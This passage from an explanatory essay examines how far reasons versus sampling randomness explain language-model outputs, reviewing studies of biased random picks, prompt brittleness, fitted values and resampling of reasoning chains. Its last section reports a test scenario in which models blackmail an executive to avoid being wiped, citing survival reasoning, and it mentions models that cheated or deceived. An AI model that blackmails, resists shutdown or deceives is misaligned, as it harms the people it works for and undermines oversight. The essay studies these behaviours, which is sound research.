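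If Tom favours either side, Maria can profit by showing that side every time. Likewise, if Maria shows heads with probability $p$ and Tom finds out, he can win $|2p - 1|$ pennies per round on average. She can only prevent this by making $p$ one half. But when Tom also plays half and half, heads and tails are both worth zero to her on average. So she has a reason to toss her coin, but no reason to show heads rather than tails in this round. If a reason favoured heads, Tom could work it out too and show tails.

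Maria's reason to toss the coin is that Tom might otherwise predict her. If he chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability, she does just as well on average by always showing heads.

Fairness can also be a reason to use chance. Suppose two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney. The philosopher John Broome argued that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Since the kidney can't be divided, a lottery does the next best thing by giving each patient an equal chance of it. The surgeon has no reason to choose one patient over the other until one wins the draw. Winning is then a reason to give that patient the kidney, but there is no reason why that patient won.

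Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, uses chance to gather information. Suppose a program has tried two ways of answering complaints once each, and only one of them worked. If it always repeats whatever has worked best so far, it may never find out that the other is usually better. A simple remedy is to have it act at random 10% of the time. This gives a reason for occasional random trials but not for any particular one. (Other methods deliberately try the options that the program knows least about, and then there is a reason for the particular trial.)

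Language models use random draws to avoid the flat, repetitive text that greedy decoding produces. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. That gave developers a good reason to sample, but it doesn't explain the result of any particular draw, just as a casino's reason for installing a roulette wheel doesn't explain why the wheel stops at 17. The sampler is also separate from the network, so its random draws are no evidence that the network treats anything as a reason to randomize.

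The developers' reason was also about the quality of the text, so it supports varying the wording of an answer but not deciding by chance whether to answer. Maria randomizes between heads and tails because she needs that choice to be unpredictable. The random refusals are more like a side effect of a method that developers adopted to avoid dull prose.

### Models asked to pick at random

A user can give a model a reason to randomize by asking it to play matching pennies or flip a coin. The model may then explain correctly why it should choose each side half the time. To do so, the network has to give "heads" and "tails" equal scores, so that the sampler picks each with equal probability. Experiments show that models are bad at this.

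*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the results of asking one model for a uniformly random pick 200 times in each of several formats.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers | Share in a fair pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 4% |
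| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |

When the prompt forbade 42, the model gave 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also gave certain numbers between 1 and 100 especially often, mostly different ones.

The bias can depend on the language of the request. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested seven models 50 times per task at temperature 1, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. GPT 5.1 gave heads in 84% of coin flips in English but 54% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French. At temperature 1, an 84/16 split means the score for heads was about 1.7 higher than the score for tails. If GPT 5.1 played matching pennies with that bias, an opponent who knew about it would win 84 rounds in 100 on average, for a profit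 of 68 pennies.

Language models seem to have trouble choosing at random even when they know the right probabilities. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, found that a Llama model could judge fairly well whether a list of 100 zeros and ones came from a coin with a given bias, but could not reliably produce such lists. They asked it for a 0 or a 1 with 101 different probabilities, 100 times each. When the prompt stated only the probability of a 1, the observed frequency was off by about 25 percentage points on average. With the best wording, which stated both probabilities, the error was about 12 points. Asking for longer reasoning made little difference to Llama and didn't reliably help other models. The error fell to about 6 points when ordinary software proposed a random 0 or 1 and the model decided whether to accept it.

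Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested a wider range of distributions with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution. The failures also affected practical tasks. For example, when models wrote multiple-choice questions, they did not spread the correct answers evenly across the positions. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models can do much better if they run code or work through the steps of a pseudo-random number generator in their chain of thought, but this takes a lot of computation for a system that needs many random picks.

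*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* suggests that models favour 42 because it appears so often in the training data. The title of *3, 7, 14, 17, 42: Instruction Tuning Installs and Sharpens Number-Choice Heuristics in Language Models* (2026) names another cause of these biases, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. People are also known to favour 7, and *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) notes that prime numbers seem more random to people because they are harder to categorize. But none of this is a reason to answer 7 when somebody has asked for a fair pick.

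In the filing-cabinet case, nobody could predict which runs would refuse, so one might blame the draw for the lack of an explanation by reasons. Here anyone can predict the answer with 97% confidence, and there is still no reason for 7 rather than 4. Being able to predict an answer is therefore not enough to explain it by reasons. No single answer of 7 is a mistake, because a fair pick could have produced it, and the fault appears only over many runs.

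A model can also respond to a difference that gives it no reason to prefer one option over another. Zheng and colleagues showed models four copies of a picture of a rose, one with a blur that people notice only when they compare the pictures carefully, and asked them to pick one at random. For a person, this is like choosing from the shelf of identical tins. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the blurred rose 44 times out of 50 in English and 50 times out of 50 in Chinese. Like the snow that led to the label "wolf", the blur explains the pick without being a reason for it.

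In another test, the models had to pick one of four buttons at random, next to a notice telling them to select B. Most of them usually selected B. Kimi K2.5 avoided B in English, and explained in one answer, "you asked for a random choice, so I selected A instead". The user's request was a reason to disregard the notice, but not a reason to select A rather than C or D.

### The object nobody thought of

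A model that says it has secretly picked a number or an object may not have made the pick at that point. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a user asks a model to think of an object, and the model replies that it has. After several questions the user gives up, and the model says the object was a teapot. The user then regenerates that last answer, and this time the model says the object was a bucket, which also fits all the earlier answers.

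A person who had thought of a teapot at the start would have to name the teapot both times. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model never committed to an object. It generates each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, so every question narrows the range of objects it could still name. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), an account of a classroom app based on the same idea, points out that the physicist John Wheeler described a version of the game for people that works this way. The players don't agree on an object beforehand, and one emerges from the questions.

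Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same text, and in a standard language model the text so far determines the network's internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that another run lacked. When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over all ten options. The models kept to a choice only when the text contained one. When the prompt stated the secret choice, that option got about 99.9% of the probability. When he let the sampler select an option and put it into the text, the models' later answers followed it about 99% of the time.

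This shows that no choice was specific to one run, but a network might still settle on the same option in every run before anyone asks for it. A model that answers 7 in 97% of calls could conceivably do so. But a strong later preference isn't evidence of an earlier choice, because the question adds text and changes the network's state. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report as evidence of a choice that already existed.

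He makes this criticism of Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied a similar guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. After each turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation which target it had selected. The answer changed at least once in nearly every game, and they concluded that the model's hidden target had drifted. Shkolnikov replies that the model may not have had a hidden target. In his own experiments, the changes almost disappeared when the text stated the choice. Luo and colleagues also found that stating the target kept the model consistent, so they and Shkolnikov disagree about what the changing answers meant.

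Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, devised a test that doesn't ask for the secret at all. They had 17 models think of a number from 1 to 10, and then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If an honest player has a number in mind, exactly one of these questions gets a yes, so the probabilities of a yes must add up to 1:

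$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{"is it } i\text{?"}) = 1$$

For 11 of the models, all from 2024 or 2025, the sum was close to 0 because they answered no to nearly everything. Three had sums near 1, but that doesn't show they had a number in mind. One of them, a version of GPT-4o, had a sum of 1.09 with ten numbers and 2.18 with three.

Shanahan and colleagues mention a simple remedy in a footnote, which is for the model to write the object in a note that the user doesn't see. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that some such note is necessary. Suppose the visible part of a hangman game shows "_ a _ e", which fits both "game" and "cake", and the user guesses M. The model should answer yes if it had chosen "game" and no if it had chosen "cake". But a model that sees only the visible conversation has the same text in both cases, so it is equally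 likely to say yes in either. Drawing at random can produce either reply, but it can't make the reply depend on a word that isn't recorded anywhere.

They also tested this by splitting each game into several copies after four turns. In one copy they asked the model for its word, and in the others they asked whether it was a particular word that would fit. Without hidden notes, four open models confirmed only their own word in 2% to 12% of games. When the software kept the models' earlier chains of thought, the figure was 82% to 98%. Many reasoning models write down a word in their chain of thought, but according to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat services delete that text between turns, so the choice is lost.

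The same reasoning applies to the filing-cabinet request. The 30 runs that end in refusal don't start with a decision to refuse that the other 70 lack, so the model had not decided to refuse this user before it wrote anything. If there is a decision, it comes with the draws that produce "I can't", or earlier if the model first writes "I should decline" in a chain of thought.

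## How much of the behaviour reasons could account for

If random sampling alone determines whether a model refuses, nobody can reliably predict the refusal from the prompt, however well they understand the model. But researchers can calculate how accurate the best possible prediction would be, and then how close the predictions from a given explanation come to that accuracy.

### The ceiling set by randomness

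Suppose half of all prompts contain a certain consideration. The model says yes with probability 0.9 when the consideration is present and 0.2 when it is absent, and nothing else in the prompt matters. Over all prompts, it says yes 55% of the time. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a yes. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is certain has an entropy of 0.

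For someone who knows nothing about the prompt, the answer has an entropy of $H(0.55)$, or 0.99 bits. Knowing whether the consideration is present lowers this to 0.47 bits if it is and 0.72 if it isn't, an average of 0.60. The reduction, calculated before rounding, is 0.40 bits, or about 40% of the uncertainty. No account based on the prompt can do better, because nothing else in the prompt affects the probabilities. The remaining 0.60 bits come from the random draw.

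This ceiling depends on the temperature. If a single draw between a "yes" token and a "no" token decides the answer, the same scores give these results:

| Temperature | Yes, if present | Yes, if absent | Uncertainty (bits) | Removed by knowing the consideration (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 6% | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 0.99 | 0.40 |
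| 2 | 75% | 33% | 0.99 | 0.13 |

The consideration has the same effect on the network's scores in every row, but the share of the uncertainty it accounts for ranges from 13% to 100%. So the share doesn't measure how responsive the network is to the consideration.

The model in the filing-cabinet example refuses 5%, 30% or 80% of messages, depending on what they say about ownership. Knowing what a message says about ownership reduces the average uncertainty about whether the model will refuse from 0.81 bits to 0.63. This is only a 23% reduction, even though ownership has a large effect on the chance of refusal. Ana's message didn't mention ownership, and knowing this raises the uncertainty from 0.81 bits to 0.88, because a 30% chance of refusal is closer to even than the overall 25%. So a factor can be part of the explanation for her refusal even though knowing it leaves us less certain what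 the model would do.

The figure also depends on how much detail one uses to describe the output. Whether an answer is a refusal has at most 1 bit of uncertainty. An exact text of 100 tokens, each with an 80% chance of being drawn, has about 32 bits of uncertainty even for someone who knows the whole prompt. Most of those bits presumably come from choices of wording that no reason determines.

### Completeness

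An explanation that removes 40% of the uncertainty may be as good as possible or may have missed something important. Economists have the same problem with theories of human behaviour. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success in predicting whether a share price will rise from its past returns, but a very poor result in predicting the movement of the Earth. In the published version of that paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022), they define a theory's completeness as the fraction of the predictable variation that it captures:

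$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

$E_{\text{naive}}$ is the average error of a crude guess that ignores the details of the case, $E_{\text{theory}}$ is the error of the theory, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error achievable with the same information. If we measure error by entropy in the yes-or-no example, the crude guess has an error of 0.99 and the account that cites the consideration has an error of 0.60. The best possible error is also 0.60, so the account is 100% complete, even though 60% of the uncertainty remains.

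To estimate the best possible error, Fudenberg and colleagues use a large table that lists the prediction that would have worked best for each distinct situation in the data. This requires many observations of each situation. These can be hard to get from people, but an engineer can run a language model on the same prompt as often as needed. However, real users rarely send identical messages, so the engineer has to choose a limited set of prompts, and the result applies only to that set.

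Fudenberg and colleagues found that theories differed widely in how complete they were. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people value gambles, was 95% complete. Its predictions were still often well off, but mostly because of variation that nobody could have predicted from the features of the gamble. Their best model of how people try to imitate a random sequence, such as coin flips, was only 24% complete, so it missed most of the pattern in people's mistakes. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several other cases in which economic models came close to 100%, including some on choices between risky options and on cooperation in repeated games. A short theory can therefore capture nearly everything predictable about people's behaviour, at least in simple experiments.

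The residual of an explanation consists of noise and the regularities that the explanation does not capture. Suppose the yes-or-no model's answers also depend on whether the prompt ends with "answer yes or no" or "answer no or yes", and half of the prompts end each way.

| Consideration | Chance of yes after "yes or no" | Chance of yes after "no or yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 98% | 82% |
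| Absent | 30% | 10% |

The averages are still 90% and 20%, so the consideration still removes 0.40 bits. But knowing both the consideration and the word order would remove 0.45 bits, so the account that cites only the consideration is now 88% complete. Adding the word order would make it 100% complete. Word order is not a reason to say yes, just as snow is not a reason to call an animal a wolf. Completeness gives credit for anything that helps to predict the output, so it measures explanation by reasons only if the theory is limited to considerations for and against. Under that limit, reasons leave 12% of the predictable behaviour in this example unexplained, in addition to the noise.

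The choice of error measure also matters. Suppose someone explains the filing-cabinet refusals by saying only that the model is wary of colleagues' offices. Measured by how often it predicts the response correctly, this explanation is 100% complete. It predicts that the model will refuse when the message mentions a colleague's office and give instructions when it doesn't. That is wrong 19% of the time, but no other prediction does better. However, the explanation leaves out that saying "the cabinet is mine" cuts the chance of refusal from 30% to 5%. Measured by entropy, it is only 60% complete. Counting correct predictions ignores any consideration that changes the odds without changing which outcome is more likely.

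A vague explanation can also score well just because it is compatible with almost any behaviour. "The model balances helpfulness against caution" fits any refusal rate for any message if the weights can be chosen afterwards. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) warn that if a theory can approximate most patterns of behaviour, its fit to the actual data is little evidence for it. They propose a companion measure, restrictiveness, which is how badly the theory fits behaviour that nobody has observed. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes how to measure this by inventing many artificial data sets and checking how closely the theory can match them. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead builds the penalty for flexibility into completeness itself, by scoring the whole range of predictions a theory allows rather than only the one that fits best. By either standard,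 "the model refuses more often when the message leaves ownership open" is a better explanation than the one about balance, because it could have turned out to be false.

### Typos and formatting

Real models respond to features of a prompt that have no bearing on the right answer. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) took questions from standard tests and changed their form but not their content. They added typos and extra spaces, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, added irrelevant material such as emotional phrases, or paraphrased the question. In samples checked mostly by another language model, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them.

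The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost, on average, across six multiple-choice tests. Each figure is for the most harmful change of its kind.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Characters around the prompt | Added material | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
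| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, since a typo may make one answer wrong and another right. Romanou and colleagues therefore also divided the variation in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four of its versions and another in two of the four. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the variance of the eight scores is 0.1875. The difference between the questions accounts for 0.0625 of this, and differences between versions account for the other 0.125, or two thirds. In the study's data, the share due to versions was roughly half for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

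Not all of that share is sensitivity to form. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not tell an answer that changed by chance from one that changed because of a typo, and they treat their figure as an upper limit. The problem is probably smallest for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero. Letting that model reason before answering made it more accurate but not much steadier. In a test with three kinds of word changes, its average loss fell only from 2.8 percentage points to 2.4.

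People also read text full of typos less reliably, and we don't conclude that they have no reasons for their answers. But if adding a blank line before a question changes the answer, the question's content can't explain the change. These tests use questions with a single right answer, so we can't assume the figures apply to refusals or hiring decisions. The tests do show that an explanation based only on a prompt's content can miss a good deal of predictable behaviour.

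### Values with noise added

Thurstone's model of human choice, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random error, belongs to a family called random-utility models. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, the options are chosen with softmax probabilities, as in the Gumbel-max method. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes this as the standard way to derive the choice rule named after the psychologist Duncan Luce. A language model sampling one token therefore behaves exactly like a person in this theory for whom each token's value is its score divided by the temperature.

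The identity is purely mathematical and fits any probabilities for a single choice, so it doesn't show that reasons account for the values and chance accounts for the rest. A 70/30 split between helping and refusing corresponds to a difference in value of 0.85, whatever caused the split. Word order, a typo or an accident of training can contribute to that difference just as a consideration can.

The theory can be tested only when the same values have to explain many choices. Suppose a model picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each rate implies a difference in value of 1, so the difference between A and C must be 2, and the model should pick A over C 88% of the time. If it picks C half the time, no set of values fits all three rates.

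Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this test to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, usually ten times per question at temperature 1. They used Thurstone's version of the theory, in which the errors follow the normal distribution and the amount of noise can differ between outcomes:

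$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average value, $\sigma$ is the size of its random fluctuation, and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. The theory is quite restrictive, since it has to account for 124,750 possible pairs with 1,000 numbers. It fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest also preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

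The good fit is evidence that the answers follow a common ranking, which reasons could explain. It is weaker evidence about how much of the behaviour the ranking covers. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same method, put all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios to a model ten times each. It judged the fit by whether the predicted and observed preferences fell on the same side of 50%. By that test, a predicted split of 95/5 counts as correct even if the actual split is 55/45, so a high score is compatible with a lot of noise.

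The order of the options causes a subtler problem. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. In both orders, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to answer. They therefore average over the two orders, which turns the $3,000 case into a 50/50 preference, and they report that this makes the theory fit much better.

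But a fixed advantage for the letter A would produce the same pattern. It would decide the answer when the two values are close and make no difference when they are far apart. Averaging over the orders would cancel it and improve the fit too. So the better fit shows that the underlying ranking is orderly, but not that picking A expresses indifference. The averaging also hides the fact that anyone who knows the order of the options can predict GPT-4o's answer to the $3,000 question with near certainty, while the fitted theory treats it as a coin flip.

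A ranking fitted to a model's stated preferences may also fail to predict what the model does elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted values in the same way and found that they predicted more than 85% of choices they had not been fitted to. It then gave models writing tasks framed as competitions, in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Two versions of each task differed only in whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low, and judges compared the resulting work. The paper reports a gap between the fitted values and the models' behaviour. If a person says they care deeply about a cause but works no harder for it, we start to doubt that it is among their motivating reasons, and the same doubt seems fair here.

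### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When a model gets something wrong, it may make the same mistake every time or a different one in each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind. For a numerical answer, the standard decomposition is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f)^2\big]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(y - \bar f)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f - \bar f)^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

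where $y$ is the right answer, $f$ is the model's answer in one run and $\bar f$ is its average answer. They call the variance's share of the total error the model's incoherence. Suppose two models each give wrong answers to yes-or-no questions 10% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of the questions, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The other fails on every question in a tenth of its runs. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, it has an error of 0.10, of which 0.01 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 90%.

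For multiple-choice questions, their main measure uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, and the error is the cross-entropy:

$$\text{error} = -\sum_c y[c] \log f[c]$$

Here $y[c]$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so the error is large when the right option gets a low probability. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, without which every error would be zero or negative.) The bias is the error of an average distribution, found by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling. If a model choosing between two options gives the right one a probability of 0.8 in one run and 0.2 in another, its average error is 1.32 bits. The averaged distribution is 50/50, which has an error of 1 bit. The remaining 0.32 bits are variance, so the incoherence is 24%.

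Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs scored by automatic tests, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. They also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimization procedure. In all these settings, variance made up a larger share of a model's error the longer it had reasoned or the more steps it had taken.

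Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, which could produce this trend by itself. To allow for this, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each science question and each software repair into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were more inconsistent, so differences in difficulty between questions can't fully explain the trend. Critics have pointed out that the trend may still come partly from the questions rather than from anything that happens to a model as it reasons. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the answers to a given question, while a long one may support any of them.

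The results on model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though the trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as networks grew. The paper's abstract emphasizes that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, which critics called selective. In their blog post, revised after the criticism, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent and claim only that size does not reliably make errors more coherent. They also describe the models as the frontier of summer 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

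A more basic objection is that high incoherence means little when the total error is tiny. With squared error on a single yes-or-no question, if the model is wrong in a fraction $p$ of runs, the bias is $p^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, is $1-p$. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 runs has an incoherence of 99.9%, while one that is always wrong has an incoherence of 0. By this definition, a broken program that answers "A" to every question is perfectly coherent. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues say they deliberately separated the type of error from its rate, and that both bias and variance fall as models grow. That is a fair defence of the measure, but "incoherent" suggests a muddled system, and a nearly perfect system can get the same score.

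Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. The critics reply that variance in outcomes doesn't show the absence of a goal, since a player who tosses a coin in matching pennies is still trying to win. Defenders of the study answer that a model with a hidden goal should repeatedly produce the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias. This is plausible for a goal that affects every task, but exam questions would be unlikely to reveal one that matters only in rare situations.

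Bias and variance also don't correspond to reasons and noise. GPT-4o's tendency to pick A could cause consistent errors without any reason behind them. If the filing-cabinet model's reasoning is about employers in some runs and lost keys in others, its answers will vary even though each may follow from a consideration. Hägele and colleagues also varied the prompt for the multiple-choice questions, using ten sets of worked examples and drawing three answers with each. Any effect of the examples on the answer counts as variance, but it isn't noise, because someone who knew which examples the prompt contained could in principle have predicted it.

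Averaging several runs reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. These averages are far easier to predict than single answers, and an explanation of them doesn't have to account for any particular answer.

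## Explaining many runs instead of one

The model refused 30 of the 100 filing-cabinet requests. It had the same reasons at the start of every run, so those reasons can't explain why it refused in those 30 and not the others. An engineer can instead ask why the chance of refusal was 30%. Counting refusals gives that number but doesn't show how it arises, and for Railton an explanation should mainly show how. One way to find out how is to look for the points in a run where the chance of refusal changes.

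### Cutting a run and regenerating the rest

To find those points, the engineer takes a finished run, cuts the text somewhere, and has the model write the rest again many times. This is called resampling. The share of new endings that are refusals estimates the chance of refusal at the cut. Repeating this at a later cut shows whether the text between the two cuts raised or lowered that chance.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* does this token by token. It takes one answer, such as the one formed by always picking the most likely token, and at each position generates completions from other tokens the model could have drawn there. This gives a measure of uncertainty at every position, whereas more familiar measures, such as the probability of the final answer token, give one number for the whole answer. The results for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, supported the hypothesis that single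 tokens can change the outcome. The probabilities of different outcomes varied much more over the course of the text than the model's confident final answers would suggest.

In a long chain of thought, sentences are easier to work with than tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 times from the start of each sentence. They used one correct and one incorrect run for each of ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The runs averaged 144 sentences.

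Suppose one of the filing-cabinet refusals has a chain of thought that starts with "The cabinet may belong to an employer." The engineer would measure that sentence's effect as follows (the numbers match the earlier example).

1. Keep the sentence and regenerate everything after it 100 times. The model refuses in 90 of the continuations.
2. Cut just before the sentence and regenerate from there 100 times. The model refuses in 30.
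3. Discard the continuations from step 2 whose first sentence makes the same point about employers in other words. There are 30 of these. The model refuses in 3 of the remaining 70, or about 4%.
4. Compare the 90% from step 1 with the 4% from step 3.

Without step 3, many of the runs that are supposed to lack the sentence would still contain its content. To decide whether two sentences make the same point, Bogdan and colleagues used software to turn each sentence into a vector and measure how similar the vectors were. They treated two sentences as different if their similarity was below the median for all pairs in the data.

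The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of outcomes:

$$\text{importance} = \sum_{a} P_{\text{without}}(a)\, \ln \frac{P_{\text{without}}(a)}{P_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

For each possible outcome $a$, the formula takes the logarithm of its probability without the sentence divided by its probability with the sentence. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's probability without the sentence. The result is 0 if the sentence makes no difference and grows as the two distributions differ more, but it doesn't show which outcomes the sentence made more or less likely. In the example, the result is 2.03, or 1.03 if the engineer skips step 3.

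By this measure, the most important sentences in the maths runs were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that returned to an earlier step. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. But a calculation can be necessary for the answer even if the model was bound to do it once it had written down its plan. The plan therefore counts as more important when all the text that follows is regenerated.

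As a check, they also prevented the network from reading a given sentence while it processed later ones, and measured how much its scores for the later tokens changed. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 runs, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected because resampling also picks up indirect effects and has its own sampling noise.

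The main practical problem is the amount of computation required. Analysing a run of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, with 100 continuations per sentence, takes about 30 million tokens. *Forking Fast* (2026) aims to estimate these changes in uncertainty more efficiently.

### Ideas that come back

Deleting a sentence may have no effect because the model makes the same point later. A new version of the filing-cabinet run could open with lost keys and then add, four sentences later, that this might be office furniture. The comparison above would count that version as a run without the idea.

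In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore cut the text wherever the idea reappears and regenerate from that point, repeating this until the idea no longer reappears. The number of rounds this takes is the idea's resilience. They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

A drawback of this stricter measure is that whether an idea returns depends on later draws, and the runs in which it never returns may differ in other ways. For example, if the runs that never mention employers are mostly ones that moved on to recommending a locksmith, the comparison partly measures the effect of thinking about locksmiths.

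### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a test scenario from the AI company Anthropic, in which a model acts as an email assistant at a fictional firm. The emails reveal that an executive plans to wipe the model at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair. Its chain of thought may include a sentence such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which looks like a motivating reason.

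The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. Software also labelled each sentence by what it did, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove and stopped reappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance under the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to between 52% and 54% would give a value of that size. Sentences that made a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the sentences about self-preservation were more of an after-the-fact rationalization than a cause.

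Values this small are hard to distinguish from chance. Two batches of 100 continuations from the same point, with nothing removed, would differ by about 0.01 on average, unless nearly all of them ended the same way, so "no detectable effect" describes the result better than "a tiny effect." The result may partly reflect that blackmail was already almost certain, or almost ruled out, at the points where these sentences appeared. It also depends on the stricter measure, since the simpler one gave similar values for every type of sentence. Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether self-preservation occurs in current models.

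Another gap is that all 80 original runs ended in blackmail, although many of their continuations could end differently. The study shows what changed the odds of blackmail in runs already heading towards it, but does not show whether thoughts of survival mattered in runs that went another way early on, or whether such thoughts help explain why some runs headed towards blackmail at all.

Deleting a sentence about survival also leaves the threat in the prompt. Every continuation still follows the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. The network could respond to the threat without writing anything about it.

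The importance of planning sentences doesn't give us a reason for the blackmail either. One of them is a proposal to send an email making clear to the executive that his affair will come out. This sentence makes blackmail more likely in roughly the way that "I'll say no" makes the clerk more likely to refuse. It is a step towards the action, and we can still ask what counted in favour of it.

Changing the prompt would test more directly whether the threat mattered. *Why Did My Model Do That?* investigates models that cheated, deceived or reported wrongdoing without anyone prompting them to. It recommends reading the chain of thought for hypotheses, then testing them by altering the prompt or the environment. It found such alterations by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but warns that it can be hard to tell what an alteration changed. For example, removing the planned wipe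 from the emails would remove the threat to the model, but also the deadline and much of the conflict with the executive.

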